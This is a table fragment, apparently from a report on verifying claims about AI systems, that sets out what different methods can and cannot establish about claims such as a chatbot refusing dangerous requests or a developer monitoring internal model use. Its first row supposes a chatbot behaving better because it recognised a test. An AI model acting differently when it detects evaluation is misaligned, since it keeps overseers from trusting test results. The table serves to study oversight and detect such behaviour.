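| The chatbot did not behave better because it recognised the test | Repeats the same error, though stored reasoning may hold clues | Cannot establish this | Can look for signs of recognition and use more realistic tests, without certainty |
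| The chatbot will refuse dangerous requests from this hospital's patients | Cannot establish this | Can show that the tested model is the one in use | Can estimate it from varied tests and samples of real conversations |
| The developer tests every update before release | Cannot establish this | Can tie a particular version to a particular test | Can check release records and interview staff |
| The developer monitors how its own staff and agents use its models | Cannot establish this | Can show that certain software was running on certain machines | Can inspect the system and estimate how much it covers |
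| The overall risk is low | Can check individual figures in the argument | Can check individual computations in the argument | Can weigh all the evidence, but others must be able to question the reasoning |
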